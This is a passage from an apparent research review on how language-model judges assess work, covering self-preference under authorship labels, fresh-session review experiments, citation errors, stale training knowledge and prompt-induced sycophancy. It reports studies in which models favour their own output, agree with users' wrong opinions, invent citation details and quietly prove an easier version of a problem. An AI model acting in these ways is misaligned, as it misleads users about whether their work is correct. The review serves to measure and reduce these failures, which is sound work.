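Song expected review in a fresh session to remove the blind spot, because the model would then receive the work as outside input, but did not measure the blind spot directly.

### Work labelled as the model's own

A user can paste a proof into a new session and still tell the model "you came up with this yesterday". Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a label in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each chose 20 items from a pool of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, covering events, characters, settings and style, and did this 30 times. They chose ingredients instead of writing text to keep writing style out of the comparison. The same ten models then rated the sets from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, dimensionality (how much the ingredients depend on each other) and tellability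 (whether they would make a story worth telling).

For each judge, the researchers paired sets the judge had chosen with sets another model had chosen, matching those the judge had rated almost the same without labels. They then showed the judge every set twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the selection of "another language model", so half the labels were false. The "your own" label raised ratings by 0.57 for dimensionality, 0.53 for originality, 0.32 for tellability and 0.29 for coherence, and it made no difference whether the label was true.

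All ten judges gave higher ratings when the label was "your own" than when it was "another language model". Compared with their ratings without labels, six gave higher ratings to sets labelled as their own and lower ratings to sets labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their ratings for the first label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings for the second. Telling a fresh model that "another AI wrote this" is therefore not a neutral introduction to a proof, since many judges mark down work with that label.

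Khullar and colleagues concluded that explicitly labelling who wrote a piece of work has little effect on how models rate it. In a new context, they told a model that a patch was its own, told it that another model wrote the patch, or said nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings under these three conditions typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

These results differ less than the two conclusions do. The average label effect on the story sets was 0.43 points on a scale spanning six points, or about 7% of the range, and half a point out of ten is 5%. Khullar and colleagues called their effect weak because they compared it with the much larger effect of the model's own turn, while Chae and colleagues were asking whether labels had any effect.

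The tasks also differ, because a judge can point to the security flaws in the patches, while originality is largely a matter of taste. Chae and colleagues also tried their labels on research proposals, which are closer to a user's new theorem. On scales from 1 to 10, the label "your own" raised the overall rating by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. For the user with the proof, this suggests that a label is more likely to affect a model's opinion that the theorem is new and exciting than its finding that step four fails. However, Chae and colleagues didn't test any task with verifiable answers, and nobody has tested labels on proofs.

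People can also include a label by accident, such as in a filename. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, gave three recent models four texts he had written and asked for a score out of 10 for writing quality. Only the filename changed, for instance from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude". Each model scored each combination of text and filename 152 times. The label effects averaged about 0.1 to 0.2 points, and the models did not consistently favour their own company. Compared with texts labelled with rival chatbots' names, texts labelled with the model's own name scored 0.04 points lower with GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.10 lower with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.05 higher with Gemini 4 Argon.

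The effects on single documents were much larger than the averages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored an answer to an exam question 0.75 points higher when the filename named Claude than when it named a rival, but scored a book excerpt 0.56 points lower. The effect also depended on how the model received the text. In a small follow-up with the exam answer, the Claude label raised Sonnet's score by about 0.7 points over no label when the text was part of the prompt, but lowered it by about 0.3 when Sonnet opened the text as a file. The follow-up also used different software, so opening the text as a file may not fully explain the change. Because the direction of the bias depends on the document, users can't correct the scores for it, but they can easily rename the file.

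Popov's labels named particular chatbots, so a model's judgements may reflect what it has learned about a competitor's reputation as well as any favour towards itself. The label "another language model" avoids this because it doesn't name a competitor.

### Unlabelled work

Measuring self-preference is harder when no label is involved, because researchers can't change who wrote a text while keeping the text the same. If GPT-5.5 gives its own story sets 5.78 out of 7 and all others 4.92, it may be biased, or its sets may be better. Researchers have tried several ways to separate these possibilities.

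Chae and colleagues used a regression on the ratings they collected without labels:

$$\text{rating} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \cdot \text{own} + u_{\text{judge}} + u_{\text{selector}} + u_{\text{set}},$$

where "own" is 1 if the judge itself chose the set and 0 otherwise. The three $u$ terms allow for strict and lenient judges, for models that choose well or badly, and for differences between the sets. What remains, $\beta_S$, is the self-preference. It was 0.18 points with all ten judges. Two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, barely distinguished between sets, placing at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. Without those two, $\beta_S$ was 0.003.

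When the researchers let the effect differ from judge to judge, the average was not significant, but the effects varied with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6 points. Some judges may favour their own choices while others mark them down, which would bring the average close to zero.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found self-preference in all eight models they tested. The models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that American physicians had submitted to a medical AI service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who had written them. If $r_{kqj}$ is the place that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer to question $q$, with 1 the best, then the bias of judge $j$ on that question is

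$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}.$$

Self-preference is the average place that the seven other judges give an answer minus the place that its author gives it. Both places are for the same answer, so a model doesn't score higher on self-preference just because it writes well. On average, the judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did.

The researchers also calculated two other measures. One compares scores out of 5 instead of places, and the other is the share of competing answers that the judge ranked below its own. The three measures give very different impressions of the same judges:

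| Judge | Places higher than other judges put it | Points above other judges' score | Share of competitors ranked below its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 0.64 | 30.2% |

Claude Opus 5 looks the most biased in the last column, but the other judges also tended to rank its answers first. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but still ranked them above those of nearly every other model. Raw scores depend on how strict a judge is, so Ansari and colleagues rely on rankings instead. A single rating in a chat, such as 9 out of 10, is not corrected for the judge's strictness.

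Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions with the authors' names visible, and self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Hiding the names therefore does little to prevent self-preference. They suggest that the judges respond to style, formatting or ways of reasoning that resemble their own.

However, the other judges can be wrong too, and the physicians' review of the answers was incomplete. A model might write detailed answers because it has learned that detail is good, and then rank detailed answers highly, whoever wrote them. This measure would then count it as biased even if it didn't recognize its own answers. For someone asking the same model again, the cause hardly matters, because the lemma would be judged too favorably either way.

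### Bias or uncertainty

Some apparent self-preference may just be poor judgement. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out a problem with a common test, which counts how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one. The test can only use questions that the judge got wrong, which tend to be ones it finds hard. A judge that can't solve a problem may not be able to tell which of two solutions is right, and if it guesses, it will choose its own about half the time, which the test would count as bias.

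The researchers added a control. They kept the judge, the question and the right answer, and replaced the judge's own wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. If $s_J(x, a, b)$ is the probability that judge $J$ prefers $a$ to $b$ on question $x$, then self-preference is the difference

$$s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R),$$

where $o_J$ is the judge's own wrong answer, $o_K$ the other model's wrong answer and $o_R$ the better answer. If the judge is equally likely to fall for both wrong answers, the difference is zero.

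On competition mathematics, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own wrong answers a 28.3% chance of beating the right one, 2.1 points lower than the chance it gave another model's wrong answers. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured remained after controlling for how the judge treated other models' wrong answers. The rest still involved the judge choosing a wrong answer, but it would have made the same kind of mistake with anyone's work.

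Some self-preference remained. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B was 23.3 points more likely to choose its own wrong answers than those of other models. Roytburg and colleagues do not deny that self-preference exists. The models in this study are old.

Their explanation doesn't account for the medical results. A judge that guessed at random would, on average, put every answer near the middle of the eight places. The weakest models' own answers would move up and the strongest models' would move down, so the two effects would roughly cancel out in the average. But Claude Opus 5 wrote the strongest answers and still placed them higher than the other judges did, and the two Qwen models wrote the weakest and had some of the smaller biases.

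### Which disagreements remain

Much of the conflict between the story and medical results could come from the kind of text the judges saw. Each story set was made up of sentences from a shared pool, so a judge never saw its own wording, while each medical answer was a complete text in its author's style. If self-preference works through style, it should appear in the medical study but not in the story study, which is what happened. But the studies also differed in design. The medical judges ranked eight answers side by side, while the story judges rated one set at a time, and nobody has run both designs on the same material.

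Differences between models are harder to explain by how they were tested. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models compare their own answers with others of about equal quality, as scored by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A choice counted only if the judge made it with the answers in either order. The baseline was how often the judge chose a given answer over an equally good one when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of comparisons, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against 42.2%. Overall, eight models favoured their own work, nine disfavoured it and three were close to neutral.

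In the medical study, by contrast, all eight judges favoured their own answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so by 0.65 places. Claude Sonnet 5 is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had a different task, so both results can be right. Yang and colleagues also used two other models to decide which answers were equally good, so a judge that disagreed with those models about quality could appear biased for or against its own answers. From this evidence, the user can't predict whether the first model, in a new session, will judge its own lemma too leniently or too harshly.

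Asking another company's model removes the authorship. A different model from the same company may not be enough, because Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked answers from their own company's two models 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. That average includes each judge's own answers, so it doesn't isolate the preference for a sibling model, which *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies with judges that never score their own output. (Models from one company may also share errors, a separate problem that a later section covers.)

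To find out whether the first model favours its own lemma, the user would need a comparison like the control by Roytburg and colleagues. The user would give the same model its own flawed proof in one new session and a similarly flawed proof from another source in a second new session. If the model accepts both, the problem is that it can't find the flaw.

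## Whether a fresh session finds more errors, and what it misses

A fresh model can still overlook the false lemma, even without the old conversation. To measure how often this happens, researchers need work with known errors, so they can count how many the new session finds and how many the old one finds. Song did this in an experiment on Cross-Context Review, the four-phase procedure described in the first section.

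### The experiment

Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 works in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the model then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Every work got a wrong fact, an internal contradiction, a problem with the setting where people would use it, a passage readers could misunderstand, and an omission. For example, a function for counting business days counted Saturdays, and a script credited OpenAI with a technical standard that Anthropic created.

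The same model reviewed every work under four conditions, three times each, which makes 360 reviews. A program compared the problems in each review with the planted errors by location, keywords and type. A reported problem that matches a planted error is a true positive (TP), one that matches nothing is a false positive (FP), and a planted error that the review doesn't report is a false negative (FN). From these counts come three measures:

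$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Precision is the share of reported problems that were planted errors, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review reported. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. Song calculated F1 for each review and averaged the results. Reviews in a fresh session listed 4.5 problems on average. Of these, 1.4 matched a planted error and 3.1 did not, so the average review missed 3.6 of the five planted errors.

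| Review | What the model saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| One review in the same session | The conversation that produced the work | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the original prompt | The request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

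The precision figures are probably too low, because a real error that nobody had planted counts as a false positive. Recall matters more to the user with the proof. Even in the fresh session, the model missed nearly three quarters of the planted errors, so a fresh review that finds no errors is weak evidence that there are none. The fresh session did better on critical errors, finding 40% of them, compared with 32% for one review in the same session, but it found fewer of the major and minor ones. Song didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance.

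### What the second version withdrew

In the first version of the paper, Song claimed that the fresh session beat all three alternatives and that the ranking held in all three runs. The statistical tests behind this used only the first run. The second version gives the F1 scores for each run:

| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| One review in the same session | 25.7% | 28.6% | excluded (19.4%) |
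| Fresh session with the original prompt | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Second review in the same session | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

The fresh session scored highest only in run 1. Its score fell 13.5 points between the first and third runs on the same 30 works, much more than its average lead of 1.5 points over a single review in the same session.

Song excluded the third run of single same-session reviews because Song couldn't confirm that its problem descriptions were the model's unedited output. The reviews ran inside a coding tool, and the session that launched them copied the results into files without keeping the raw output. In the excluded run, 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The other runs also lack raw output, and Song calls them unverified.

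Excluding the suspect run changes the conclusion. It raises the average for one review in the same session from 24.5% to 27.1%. Song then compared the fresh session with each alternative, using averages over the runs. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, was 0.26 for one review in the same session, 0.057 for the fresh session with the prompt and 0.004 for the second review in the same session. With the suspect run included, all three would have been below the usual threshold of 0.05.

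Language is also a confound. In the old sessions the model reviewed in Korean, following the conversation, but in new sessions it mostly reviewed in English. English might have helped if the model reasons better in it, or it might have hurt because the matching program looked for keywords from Korean descriptions of the errors. Song is uncertain which way the effect goes.

Song still claims that a second look works better in a fresh session than in the original one, but no longer claims that a fresh session beats a single self-review.

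Even the surviving claim depends partly on the instructions. A follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), includes the prompts from the experiment's script. For the second same-session review, the model was asked to focus on parts it had not pointed out before. A model that obeyed would leave out errors it had already reported, which would lower the second review's score without making the review less useful.

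A fairer comparison is how many errors two reviews find between them. In run 1, a first and a second same-session review together matched 53 of the 150 errors, and two fresh reviews matched 64. But another pairing of the fresh runs matched only 45. The results vary so much between runs that these totals don't show whether a second review works better in the same session or a fresh one.

The old sessions in this experiment were also quite unlike the user's chat. They contained a request and the resulting work, without a hopeful user or eighty messages of compliments. The planted errors came from separate sessions, so the model had not made or defended them in the conversation. Song's results therefore can't show how much a new session helps someone whose chatbot has repeatedly praised the flawed step.

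### Whether a new session finds different errors

A new session could be valuable without finding more errors, if it found different ones. In the follow-up, Song measured this by dividing the number of errors that both of two reviews found by the number that at least one of them found:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If one review finds errors 1, 2 and 3 and another finds errors 2, 3 and 4, they share 2 of the 4 errors found, an overlap of 50%.

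| Pair of reviews | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Claude in the old session, twice | 61.8% |
| Claude in the old session and in a fresh one | 59.9% |
| Claude in a fresh session, twice | 52.2% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, both without the conversation | 46.1% |
| Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both without the conversation | 36.5% |

Moving Claude to a fresh session changed its findings no more than repeating the review did. Findings overlapped less between different models, though this may be partly because of how many problems each model reports. In run 1, one fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together matched 85 of the 150 errors, 21 more than two fresh reviews by Claude, a statistically significant difference. The advantage over two reviews by GPT-5.4 was small and not significant, so some of the gain over two Claude reviews may have come from using a stronger reviewer.

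GPT-5.4 on its own scored an F1 of 32.1% when it saw only the work, and Claude in a fresh session scored 28.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 27.0%. On this evidence, switching to another company's model isn't worthwhile if that model is much weaker.

### Fresh sessions and proofs

Song's works contained no mathematical proofs. The closest evidence for the user's situation comes from *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system of several AI agents that plan, write and check proofs of open research problems. *QED* reports that when a model writes and checks a proof in one session, its earlier reasoning contaminates the check, and it tends to accept flawed arguments. The developers' earliest attempts used the same model in separate calls, which kept the reasoning from leaking into the check, but the model still often missed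 subtle flaws in its own proofs.

These observations are consistent with removing the conversation solving only part of the problem. However, An and colleagues don't say how many proofs they looked at or how often each failure occurred, so they are reporting their experience as developers, not a measured effect. They attribute the remaining failures to reasoning tendencies that the writer and the checker share, but a model that lacked the ability to find such flaws would have produced the same result.

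In the finished system, however, the verifier receives the original problem and the proof without the writer's reasoning. It first checks, among other things, that the proof addresses the exact problem, that every cited theorem exists and applies, and that the parts of the argument fit together. It checks each step only if the proof passes this first stage. The developers had found that a model asked to do all of this at once spread its attention and missed critical problems.

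With GPT-5.5 as both writer and verifier, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and mathematicians in the relevant fields accepted all 17. The same model in a separate session can therefore be reliable when it accepts a proof, at least inside a system built around strict checks. But 17 is a small sample. If wrong acceptances occur independently at a rate $r$, the chance of seeing none in 17 is $(1-r)^{17}$, which stays above 5% until $r$ reaches about 16%. The rate of wrong rejections is also unknown, since some of the other 197 proofs may have been correct.

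An and colleagues didn't test which feature made the verifier reliable. They removed several components on two probability problems but always kept the writer and verifier separate. A user who opens a new chat and asks "Is this proof right?" reproduces that separation but none of the other checks, so the record of 17 out of 17 doesn't apply to that chat.

### False references

A fresh session may read a claim without bias and still be unable to check it. This happened when Song applied Cross-Context Review to his own paper. One session wrote the draft, and a second, without the history, found 15 errors, including two serious mismatches between numbers in the abstract and in the tables. A later independent session, assigned to verify the references, found wrong author names in 7 of the 15 references. Three listed invented co-authors and four had wrong initials. Three works cited in the text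 were missing from the reference list.

The earlier reviewer had checked the numbers, logic and structure, but not whether the authors existed. Song suggests that models tend not to question academic citations because they can't verify them without outside tools, and he says each new session brings a new perspective. But the later session also had a narrower task, and a reviewer given that task might have found the names even without a fresh session.

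The check of the references didn't catch everything either. The first public version said Tsui had found that the self-correction blind spot rose from 45.2% to 79.2% as tasks became more complex, but those figures are not in Tsui's paper. Song removed them for the second version after comparing every citation with its source. A reviewer can confirm that a paper and its authors exist without noticing that the paper doesn't contain the claim.

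In mathematics, a false citation can invalidate the whole argument. An and colleagues report that a high percentage of the citations in research proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 contained errors, such as an invented theorem or a source that didn't contain the result. Their verifier opens each source, compares the wording of the theorem and checks that its conditions hold. When they turned this check off, a key step in one proof relied on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished notes.

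In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies in which models tried to fix their own answers, and concluded that the models had difficulty producing good feedback. Correction worked well when reliable feedback came from outside, such as from running code. Models have improved greatly since then, but no model can check a citation against a source it can't access. If the user's lemma depends on a published theorem, the fresh model needs the text of that theorem or a way to look it up.

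### When missing context hides an error

Companies that sell coding tools recommend fresh reviewers, although Anthropic's guide to Claude Code gives no measurements of the benefit. The UT Austin slides include one prompt for self-review, in which the model reviews the change it has just made, and another for fresh review, in which a new session gets only a file with the changed lines (a "diff").

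A diff often leaves out information that the reviewer needs. *AI in the PR review loop*, Anthropic's course on reviewing proposed code changes, works through an example from an insurer's website. A new panel requests data from an older internal system every time the page redraws it. The code looks ordinary in the diff, but the project's plan requires the panel to store the data because the older system allows only 50 requests a second. The reviewer reports the problem only because it has also read the plan.

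OpenAI describes a similar case where someone renames a field in a program's output. This looks like tidying up but can break programs that rely on the old name. An experienced colleague may remember why the name has to stay, but a new contributor or an AI agent probably won't know.

Some measured results exist, but they come from companies testing their own products. *Custom Code Review Rules in AGENTS.md* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a leading model reviewing diffs missed 42% of the project-specific requirements that experienced reviewers would notice. With the requirements written down as rules, it caught 98%. Part of this large improvement may show only that a model can apply a rule it has been given.

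OpenAI also reports on its alignment blog that giving the reviewer access to the whole code base and permission to run the code improved both precision and recall. A summary of a talk by OpenAI researcher Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, likewise says that reviewing with the whole code base significantly outperformed reviewing the diff alone. The code's writer and reviewer were part of the same Codex model, so the improvement came from better information and not from a different company's model.

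Song's experiment gives little evidence that a fresh session misses errors because it lacks the original request. Song labelled one type of planted error "contextual", meaning that the work would fail in its intended setting. The fresh session found 13% of these errors (about 12 of 90 opportunities), its lowest rate for any type, while one review in the original session found 18% (about 11 of 60). If the missing request explained the difference, a fresh session that had the request should have done better, but it found only 9%. The counts are also small.

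In the follow-up, Song compared reviews with and without the original request for three other models. Leaving it out changed F1 by −0.2 points for GPT-5.4, +2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song didn't test these differences for significance, and the gain for Flash shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. For contextual errors, the choice of reviewer made a bigger difference than the request did. GPT-5.4 found 26–31% of them with or without the request, while every other reviewer found 9–18%.

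These results needn't conflict with those from the coding companies. Song's requests were fixed prompts for standard tasks such as a tutorial or a date function, and a reviewer could find many of the planted errors from the work alone. A reviewer who reads carefully can see that the date function counts Saturdays, but would have to be told about the limit of 50 requests a second. Context helps when the work is wrong because of facts outside it, and the user has to know which facts those are.

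### Passing on evidence without praise

A fresh model checking a proof also needs to see the problem as the user first stated it. An and colleagues noticed that models sometimes changed the problem slightly, for instance by strengthening an assumption or covering only a special case, and then proved the easier version. A fresh model that sees only the finished proof can correctly report that it is valid without noticing that the problem was changed.

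Pasting in the whole chat would supply this, along with all the compliments. The user has to separate the two. A good test is whether the fresh model can check the material or use it as a stated assumption. A definition passes, as does a calculation. "The other AI was convinced" doesn't, because all the fresh model can do with it is believe it or not. For the user's chat, the sorting might look like this:

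| In the old chat | In the document for the fresh model |
|---|---|
| "Your patch closes the gap in step four beautifully." | The patch, written out in full as part of step four |
| "We've established that the function is bounded." | The proof that it is bounded, or "Assume that the function is bounded" |
| "It worked in every case I tried!" | The program, the range of cases and the output |
| "The lemma follows from a classical theorem." | The exact statement of the theorem, its conditions and its source |
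| "Publishable, 9 out of 10." | Nothing |

The document can include the first model's arguments, since a proof consists of arguments. If the proof needs the chatbot's explanation, from message fifty, of why an exception doesn't arise, any reader would need it too. The user leaves out the first model's opinion of the argument.

A reviewer can also check code without seeing the session in which it was written. Anthropic recommends telling the reviewer which work to examine, which plan to compare it with and what counts as a problem. It also suggests asking only for gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements, to prevent a long list of trivial complaints.

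Users sometimes forget to include a definition, and the fresh model may then object that a term has no meaning. It is better to add the definition to the document and open another session than to explain the term in the same chat. If the objection disappears, the missing definition probably caused it, though the two sessions may have differed by chance. If the model raises the objection again, the problem is more likely to be in the proof.

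Someone who keeps revising the document and opening new sessions will eventually get a review without objections, even for a bad proof, because each review misses many errors. The user should therefore keep every version with its objections, and count an objection as answered only when a specific addition answers it, not when a later review doesn't mention it.

### Stale knowledge

Some missing context is about the world rather than the project. A model learns from text collected up to a certain date, and starting a new session doesn't extend that date. The following thought experiment, which none of the works cited here tested, shows what can go wrong.

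The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed, concerns systems of equations of the form

$$x_i - x_j = b_{ij} \pmod p,$$

where $p$ is a large enough constant. Suppose that some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations. According to the conjecture, it is still NP-hard to find values that satisfy even 1% of them, which means that no efficient method exists unless a whole class of famously difficult problems is easy. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at UT Austin, reported that OpenAI had released a proof on 6 October 2026, with a Lean certificate. The conjecture is now a theorem.

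Suppose a user asks a fresh model, "Has the Unique Games Conjecture been proved?" The model's training data ends before October 2026, and it can't search the web. It will very likely answer no, and it may add that experts disagree about whether the conjecture is true. Many did disagree while it was open. Aaronson writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, never doubted it but many of her colleagues did. The question is neutral and there is no earlier conversation to influence the answer, but the answer is still false because all the model's training data about the conjecture dates from when it was open.

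The same model will probably give the same answer in every new session. Another company's model with equally old data would probably agree with it. (A later section deals with such shared errors.)

If the user had pasted Aaronson's post into the original chat, the first model would have had good reason to say the conjecture had been proved, while the fresh model would have denied it. In the notation used earlier, $P_m(v \mid w, q, c)$ would be higher for the right answer and $P_m(v \mid w, q)$ for the wrong one, because the context $c$ included the post. A user who has learned to distrust long conversations might mistakenly believe the fresh model.

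If the user tells the fresh model "this was proved in October" and it agrees, it may be deferring to the user, as the models did when Bensal and colleagues gave them notes of a user's false beliefs. A dated source is better, because the model can at least examine what the source reports. Letting the model search is better still. The day after the release, a search could already have found Aaronson's post and Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), about three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own result before the AI proof came out.

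The user could also run the Lean certificate, whose result doesn't depend on any model's training date. Aaronson reported in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026) and the posts before it that Moshkovitz has since studied the proof closely with Khot and other expert colleagues, and that she gave a three-hour public lecture on it in November.

Song measured a related problem in the follow-up. Of the 1,995 false positives from models other than Claude, a keyword search classified 187 (9.4%) as coming from the reviewer's own knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist. Song suggests that differences in the models' training data explain these errors, but did not check the classification by hand.

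If the user's proof relies on the Unique Games theorem, a fresh model with stale knowledge may object that the proof depends on an unproved conjecture. Because the objection is to a specific step, the user can look up that step and find that the objection is out of date.

A mistaken judgement of originality is harder to notice. OpenAI released 372 results on the same day as the Unique Games proof. If one of them already contains the user's theorem, a model with older training data may call the theorem new, and a user who hopes to publish has little reason to question that. Whoever checks originality has to search the recent literature, and should record the search date next to the verdict.

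## How the wording of the question steers the answer

A new session starts empty, but then the user has to type a question. In the notation used earlier, a cold evaluation is a draw from $P_m(v \mid w, q)$, so it still depends on the question $q$. If the user with the proof writes "I finally proved it! Is it publishable?", some of the old chat's enthusiasm comes along. There are at least four ways to ask:

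| Who seems to be asking | Question | What it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Proud author | "I've proved a new theorem and I'm sure it's publishable. What do you think?" | Agreement with the user |
| Third party | "Someone sent me this proof and thinks it's publishable. What do you think?" | Agreement with a stranger, which is easier to withhold |
| Hostile critic | "This proof is wrong. Find the mistakes." | A list of mistakes, even if there are none |
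| Fixed rubric | "For each numbered step, state whether it follows from the assumptions and earlier steps. If one doesn't, explain why. If all do, say so." | A finding for each step, with "no error" as an acceptable result |

Every version except the rubric contains a verdict, which the model reads before giving its own.

### Opinions inside the question

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small open models multiple-choice exam questions along with a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B". The stated answer was always wrong, and the models chose it 63.7% of the time on average. In some prompts the user also claimed to be a beginner or a professor, which changed the rate by at most 4.4 points for any model. Grammatical person had a larger effect, with agreement 13.6 points higher on average when the prompt stated the belief in the first person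 ("I") than in the third person ("they").

Those models are old and weak, but Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar difference in four much newer ones, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series plus Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option to questions that each model had answered correctly. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it was the user's than when it came from a friend or another person, but they followed experts and textbooks far more often than they followed the user. The third-party wording therefore helps only if the third party has no credentials, and "A professor told me this proof is sound" is probably worse than "I think this proof is sound".

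Leaving an opinion out of the prompt reduces sycophancy more than attributing it to someone else. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 questions on debatable topics and reworded each as matching statements, beliefs and convictions, such as "I am convinced that ...". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to them all, and two of those models scored the responses for sycophancy. Responses to the questions scored close to zero, 24 percentage points below responses to the other forms. Among the other forms, scores rose with the certainty expressed and were somewhat higher when the opinion was attributed to "I" than to "the user".

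The researchers then tried several remedies on the non-questions. Lower scores, in the statistical model's units, mean less sycophantic answers. Answers scored 1.13 with no remedy, 0.51 when the prompt told the model not to be sycophantic, 0.16 when the model first rewrote the statement as a question, and −0.55 when a separate model did the rewriting. Replacing "I" with "the user" helped less than the instruction did.

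A plain question gives the model no opinion to agree with, so a low agreement score is partly built into the test. The study also can't show that questions produce more accurate replies, because its topics had no right answers.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) measured accuracy in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*. They gave 14 open-weight models about 42,600 factual questions and stated a right or wrong opinion in 21 ways. The models answered 57% correctly when the prompt contained no opinion. The most harmful wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which reduced accuracy to 28% when X was wrong. The next most harmful wording attributed the wrong answer to an expert and reduced accuracy by 16 points. X is literally the right reply to "What do we think?", and Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may change the task. Still, someone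 who has spent an evening working with a chatbot can easily write "we proved" in the new session, and should change it.

Wrong opinions were more harmful on hard questions. In science and technology, they overturned 47% of the models' correct answers to the hardest questions, compared with 11% of those to the easiest. A new theorem is likely to be hard for a model, so the user with the proof has more reason than most to keep opinions out of the prompt.

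Stating an opinion can also help. Across all topics, when the stated opinion was right, the models corrected about 53% of the answers they had got wrong. But users ask because they don't know whether their opinion is right.

### Questions that look neutral

Even when a question states no opinion, different reasonable wordings can get different answers. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Models said yes 71% of the time to "Should I go with Luna?", 48% to "Is Luna the better choice?", and 31% when the prompt for that second question also named the alternative, Willow. Each figure averages over both options, so a preference for one name can't explain the differences. For the proof, "Is this ready to submit?" may likewise get more approval than "Is this better than the known proof?", partly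 because it sets a lower standard.

Parikh also compared the plain question with "Luna is the better choice, right?" Older models tended to agree slightly more with the second form, while many newer ones agreed less. The change was +4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, −28 for GPT-6.1 Sol and −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less with "right?" and 48 points more with "I've settled on". The newer models seem to resist a particular wording rather than pressure in general, so a user can't rely on that resistance when the same wish is phrased differently.

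Sounding unsure didn't help either. In 103 models, "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" got more agreement than the version with "right?". This seems to contradict Dubois and colleagues and Seo and colleagues, who found that confident opinions had more influence than hesitant ones. Part of the explanation is that "maybe" weakens the claim, so a model can agree that Luna might be better and also that Willow might be. When Parikh tried to limit that reading with "I should go with Luna, maybe?", the gap shrank from 27 to 21 points. The decisions also had no correct answers, unlike the factual questions Seo and colleagues used.

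### An opinion before or after the answer

A user can also give the opinion after the fresh model has answered, for example by replying, "Are you sure? I think step four is fine." Shapira and colleagues tested both orders and found that more credible sources generally had more influence in both. But the results for individual questions were only moderately correlated between the two orders (0.49), so a model that resists an opinion in the first message may still give in to it later.

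It is hard to say whether a false claim does more harm before or after the model answers, because studies often count the two cases differently. For example, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which covers 1.2 million medical trials, counted any wrong answer that matched the claim when the claim came first. When the claim came after the model's answer, the study included only trials in which that answer was correct. The first count can include mistakes the model would have made anyway, so a difference between the two rates wouldn't isolate the effect of timing.

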